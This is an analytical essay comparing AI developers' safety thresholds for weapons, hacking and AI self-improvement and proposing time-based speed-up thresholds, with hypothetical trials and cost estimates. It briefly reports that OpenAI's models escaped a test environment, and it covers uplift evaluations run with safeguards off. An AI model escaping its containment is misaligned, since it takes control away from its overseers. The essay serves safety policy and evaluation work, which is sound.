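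In a footnote's example, computing and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires a larger ratio. According to the wording quoted in a forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a model reaches this level if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it brings about a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the calendar time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The company has to sustain that pace for several months. The High level is closer to a saving in labour, since the model's effect has to be comparable to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

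According to the post, OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, and its threshold comes too late. At five times the 2024 pace, three months of research would produce 15 months' worth of progress before anyone could confirm that the company had reached the threshold.

The post's alternative is to halt when an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. If the horizon is now about a working week and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach two months in roughly eleven months. But a time horizon doesn't measure how fast research goes, and METR would need tasks that take people months to measure one that long.

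Google's equivalent level has no numerical threshold. A model reaches that level if Google has used the model to speed up AI development and progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates.

| Document | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | New ability | No threshold | Overall progress, twice as fast |
| OpenAI's framework | New ability | Time or cost at High, new ability at Critical | Labour saved at High, overall progress five times as fast at Critical |
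| Google's framework | Any help that adds severe expected harm | Any help that adds severe expected harm | Overall progress, no number |
| EU code | New ability or greater impact | New ability, greater impact or scale | No rate |
| California's law | Expert-level help | Attack without meaningful human oversight | No rate |

The table leaves out thresholds for full automation of research, which Anthropic and Google also have.

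Time-based thresholds suit AI research better than weapons, partly because the speed of AI research is itself the danger. AI researchers make progress unaided, so the time they take can serve as a baseline, whereas many of the people covered by a weapons threshold would never finish a weapon without AI. A company also has records of its own past progress. Google's framework allows it to judge its AI research levels partly from such records, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

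These reasons for leaving out a number are much weaker for hacking than for biology. Professionals already carry out attacks, evaluators can time people on practice networks, and investigators can measure how long companies take to repair flaws.

### Anthropic's ratio in use

Anthropic's threshold is numerical, but people still disagree about whether the company has crossed it. In August, SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic believed it had not reached the doubling but was less confident of this than before. In early November, after METR had published its assessment, Cotra thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not done so by mid-July.

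Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, follows what happened next in the company's securities filings. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.

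Both can be true, because the policy allows Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling. Allowing forecasts makes sense because the measure can otherwise confirm an acceleration only after the research is over. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, and Anthropic didn't state in the filing which models it had in mind or how fast it expected progress to become.

Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself require Anthropic to stop. Its plans include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it is clearly ahead of every competitor. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

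### Writing out a time threshold

A developer can't use a ratio such as "twice as fast" until it has specified what the ratio compares. In a hypothetical hacking exercise on a practice network, for example, people start when a software flaw becomes public and finish when they retrieve a marked file. In this example, most companies with similar networks repair such flaws within ten days.

| What to specify | Invented threshold | Closest existing wording |
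|---|---|---|
| Users | Computing graduates with no security experience | Anthropic's well-funded team with recent PhDs |
| Task | The whole chain, from published flaw to marked file | Anthropic's "end-to-end" design and use of a weapon |
| Clock | Elapsed days, waiting included | OpenAI's "wall-clock time" |
| Baseline | Tools of 2022, without generative AI | Anthropic's best AI models of 2023 |
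| Deadline | 10 days | None |
| Budget | $2,000 of computing each, up to 20 runs at once | Anthropic's limit of five times the cost of its researchers |
| Confidence | Over the threshold unless a trial rules it out with 90% confidence | Anthropic's "plausible", for the role of automation |

Written out, the threshold would be:

*With the model and this budget, a quarter of the users finish the whole exercise within ten days, and they reach that point at least twice as fast as similar people with the tools of 2022. The developer treats the model as over the threshold unless a trial rules this out with 90% confidence.*

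The speed-up factor here is the number of days until a quarter of the unaided group has finished, divided by the number of days until a quarter of the AI group has finished. It can be calculated even if most people never finish. The developer would run the trial with the model's safeguards switched off, because the trial is meant to test whether the model needs them.

Suppose three models go through 30-day trials with 100 people in each group. For comparison, a pass/fail threshold requires the share of participants who finish by day 30 to rise by at least 20 percentage points.

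| Result | No AI | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished by day 10 | 5% | 8% | 30% | 22% |
| Day by which a quarter had finished | 24 | 20 | 8 | 11 |
| Speed-up factor | | 1.2 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Finished by day 30 | 30% | 33% | 34% | 55% |
| Pass/fail threshold | | Not reached | Not reached | Reached |
| Time threshold | | Ruled out | Reached | Not ruled out |

Model A stays below both thresholds, while Model B crosses only the time-based one. Almost everyone who succeeds with Model B would have succeeded anyway, so a pass/fail test finds almost no effect, but the share of people who finish while most targets are still open rises from 5% to 30%. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 trials. The Active Site trial found a much weaker version of this pattern in cell culture.

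Model C misses the deadline by one day on the best estimate. But with only 100 people in the trial, the true share who would finish by day 10 could be as high as about 28%. The developer therefore can't rule out that a quarter would finish by then, and has to safeguard the model. If the same percentage finished in a trial of 400 people, the developer could just rule it out. The burden of uncertainty falls on the developer, who can pay for a larger trial or accept the safeguards.

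The deadline and the speedup factor exclude different models. If companies took 20 days to repair flaws, Model A would meet the deadline but fall short of the required factor, because it saves only four days. If they took seven days, Model B would miss the deadline despite its factor of 3.

### Objections

**There is no natural cut-off.** Nothing special happens when progress goes from 1.97 times the old pace to 2, but thresholds for new abilities have the same problem. After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July, experts disagreed about whether the models had reached the Critical level for hacking, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). One thought the wording might require a more severe kind of flaw, while another thought that if this didn't cross the threshold, OpenAI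 had to explain how the threshold worked. A numerical threshold would at least make it clear what people disagree about.

For hacking, the time defenders need for repairs also provides a non-arbitrary cut-off. AI research has nothing similar, so a factor of 2 is a convention there. A developer can make the cut-off less abrupt with graded responses, as Google does with "alert thresholds" that prompt closer analysis before a model reaches a critical level.

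**Baselines drift as everyone uses AI.** Tying the baseline to a fixed year solves part of this problem. OpenAI compares biological help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold uses the best AI models of 2023. Recruiting people who will work without AI is still hard, and what they have learned from AI may have changed how long they take unaided. Evaluators could record unaided times once and reuse them, but later trials would then lose random assignment.

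A fixed baseline also measures the total effect of AI rather than what one new model adds. If every public model already triples attackers' speed, safeguards on the latest one may achieve little. Google therefore considers in its risk assessments whether other public models have the same capability with weaker safeguards. Developers need to compare a new model with both the fixed baseline and existing public models to see how much danger there is and how much of it a release would add.

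The strongest practical objection is that long trials don't fit release schedules. The Active Site trial took more than a year to set up. But not every decision has to follow the release schedule. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months instead of with each model, and in 2024 it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The two trials a year that METR proposes could fit a similar schedule.

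Six months is still long enough for time horizons to triple at their current pace. Between trials, a developer would have to assume that a clearly stronger model is over the threshold, or rely on quicker tests.

**A speed-up means little when almost no one succeeds without AI.** If one person in 100 finishes without AI, taking 28 days, and two in 100 finish with it, the faster taking 7 days, someone could report a fourfold speed-up based on three people. The hypothetical threshold avoids this by requiring a quarter of users to finish.

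However, a quarter would be far too high for the worst weapons. The right share depends on how many people might try:

minimum share = successes that society could cope with ÷ expected attempts

If 40 people might try and defenders could handle ten successes, they could tolerate a 25% success rate. If 1,000 might try, they could tolerate only 1%. To rule out a 1% success rate with 90% confidence, evaluators would need to test about 230 people with AI and see none succeed. For a weapon that could cause a pandemic, even one success would be too many, so no trial of realistic size could show that the risk is low enough. Developers would have to rely on expert judgement and on tests of the separate steps.

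**Ordinary productivity gains would trigger safeguards.** They wouldn't trigger the invented threshold, which times only a harmful chain of tasks.

In AI research the objection is partly right, because the harmful project and the ordinary work are the same. Anthropic tries to separate them by excluding growth in staff, computing and general productivity from its threshold. OpenAI's High level includes ordinary productivity gains, since it is set at the equivalent of an assistant for every researcher. Whether that is a fault depends on what a developer must do when a model reaches the level. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, which seems proportionate, but a halt to development would not be.

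**AI also helps defenders.** Google recommends only moderately strong security for models that reach its hacking level, partly because automated defence might help society adapt. A time threshold can account for this by basing its deadline on how quickly defenders repair flaws. If AI helps most companies repair flaws in five days instead of ten, Model B no longer reaches the threshold.

However, the evaluator should use repair times that defenders have already achieved rather than times they might achieve later. In biology the adjustment would probably be smaller, because producing and distributing a vaccine involves physical steps that AI can't easily shorten.

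### Three ways to use a time score

A measure of time saved could replace a pass/fail capability test, give early warning before a model passes that test, or be used alongside it as a second measure. For AI research, Google already uses time as an early warning, and Anthropic uses it as a second measure. Google ranks substantial acceleration below full automation of a research team and calls for less security at that level. One of Anthropic's thresholds can be met by either full substitution for its researchers or a doubling of pace. Anthropic met that threshold in November on the basis of the expected pace, although Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its researchers.

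The invented hacking exercise gives a rough idea of the costs. Suppose each participant works 80 hours over the 30 days at $50 an hour. Paying two groups of 100 would then cost $800,000, and computing for the AI group adds up to $200,000. These figures leave out staff and the practice network, which could cost as much again.

**Replacing pass/fail** would be cheaper than the full trial. The AI group could stop on day 10, since later finishes don't count, and the unaided group could stop on day 20, because a twofold difference would be clear by then. That would halve the paid hours and bring the total to $600,000. But if a fourth model let only 10% of people finish by day 10 and 90% by day 30, it would fall below the time threshold even though it would be extremely useful for attacking a company that never repairs its software. Replacement would also discard the cheap automated tests that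 still work well for models that fail outright.

**An early warning** could come from a small study of people who already succeed at the attack. Thirty security professionals might spend two days each on its slowest steps, using AI for some tasks and not for others. At $150 an hour, their time would cost $72,000. A speed-up of at least 1.5 would trigger the full trial. If one model in four reached that threshold, the average cost per model would be about $322,000, compared with $1 million if every model got the full trial.

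The weakness is that how much a model helps professionals may not predict how much it helps novices. Nearly all the novices failed RAND's harder exercises, and within months agents solved them. A model that suddenly becomes able to do the whole job alone could skip the stage where it only speeds people up.

A second score adds little to the cost of a trial the developer is already running, because staff only need to record when each person starts, works and finishes. But it also raises the risk of a false alarm. If each score has a 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one could approach 10%. Halving that chance to 2.5% for each score keeps the total no higher than 5%, but requires about 18% more people and raises the trial's cost to roughly $1.2 million.

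| Option | Approximate cost per model | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time replaces pass/fail | $600,000 | Slow but widespread new ability |
| Early warning, then full trial | $322,000 on average | Sudden gains among novices |
| Time beside pass/fail | $1.0 to $1.2 million | Effects too small for the trial to detect |

The second score is the best of the three for a hacking trial that a developer already plans to run, since it would catch both Model B and the slow but widely useful fourth model. An early warning makes more sense for expert work in biology, where full trials are slow and evaluators can time separate steps with harmless substitutes. Participants aren't the main expense in AI research. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about half a person-year of work, but it depended on data that few companies would share.

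When the two scores disagree, the right response is also open to argument, and the developer usually decides. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises that framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. A developer could reduce the problem by stating before the trial that reaching either threshold requires safeguards, and by letting an outside body judge the result.
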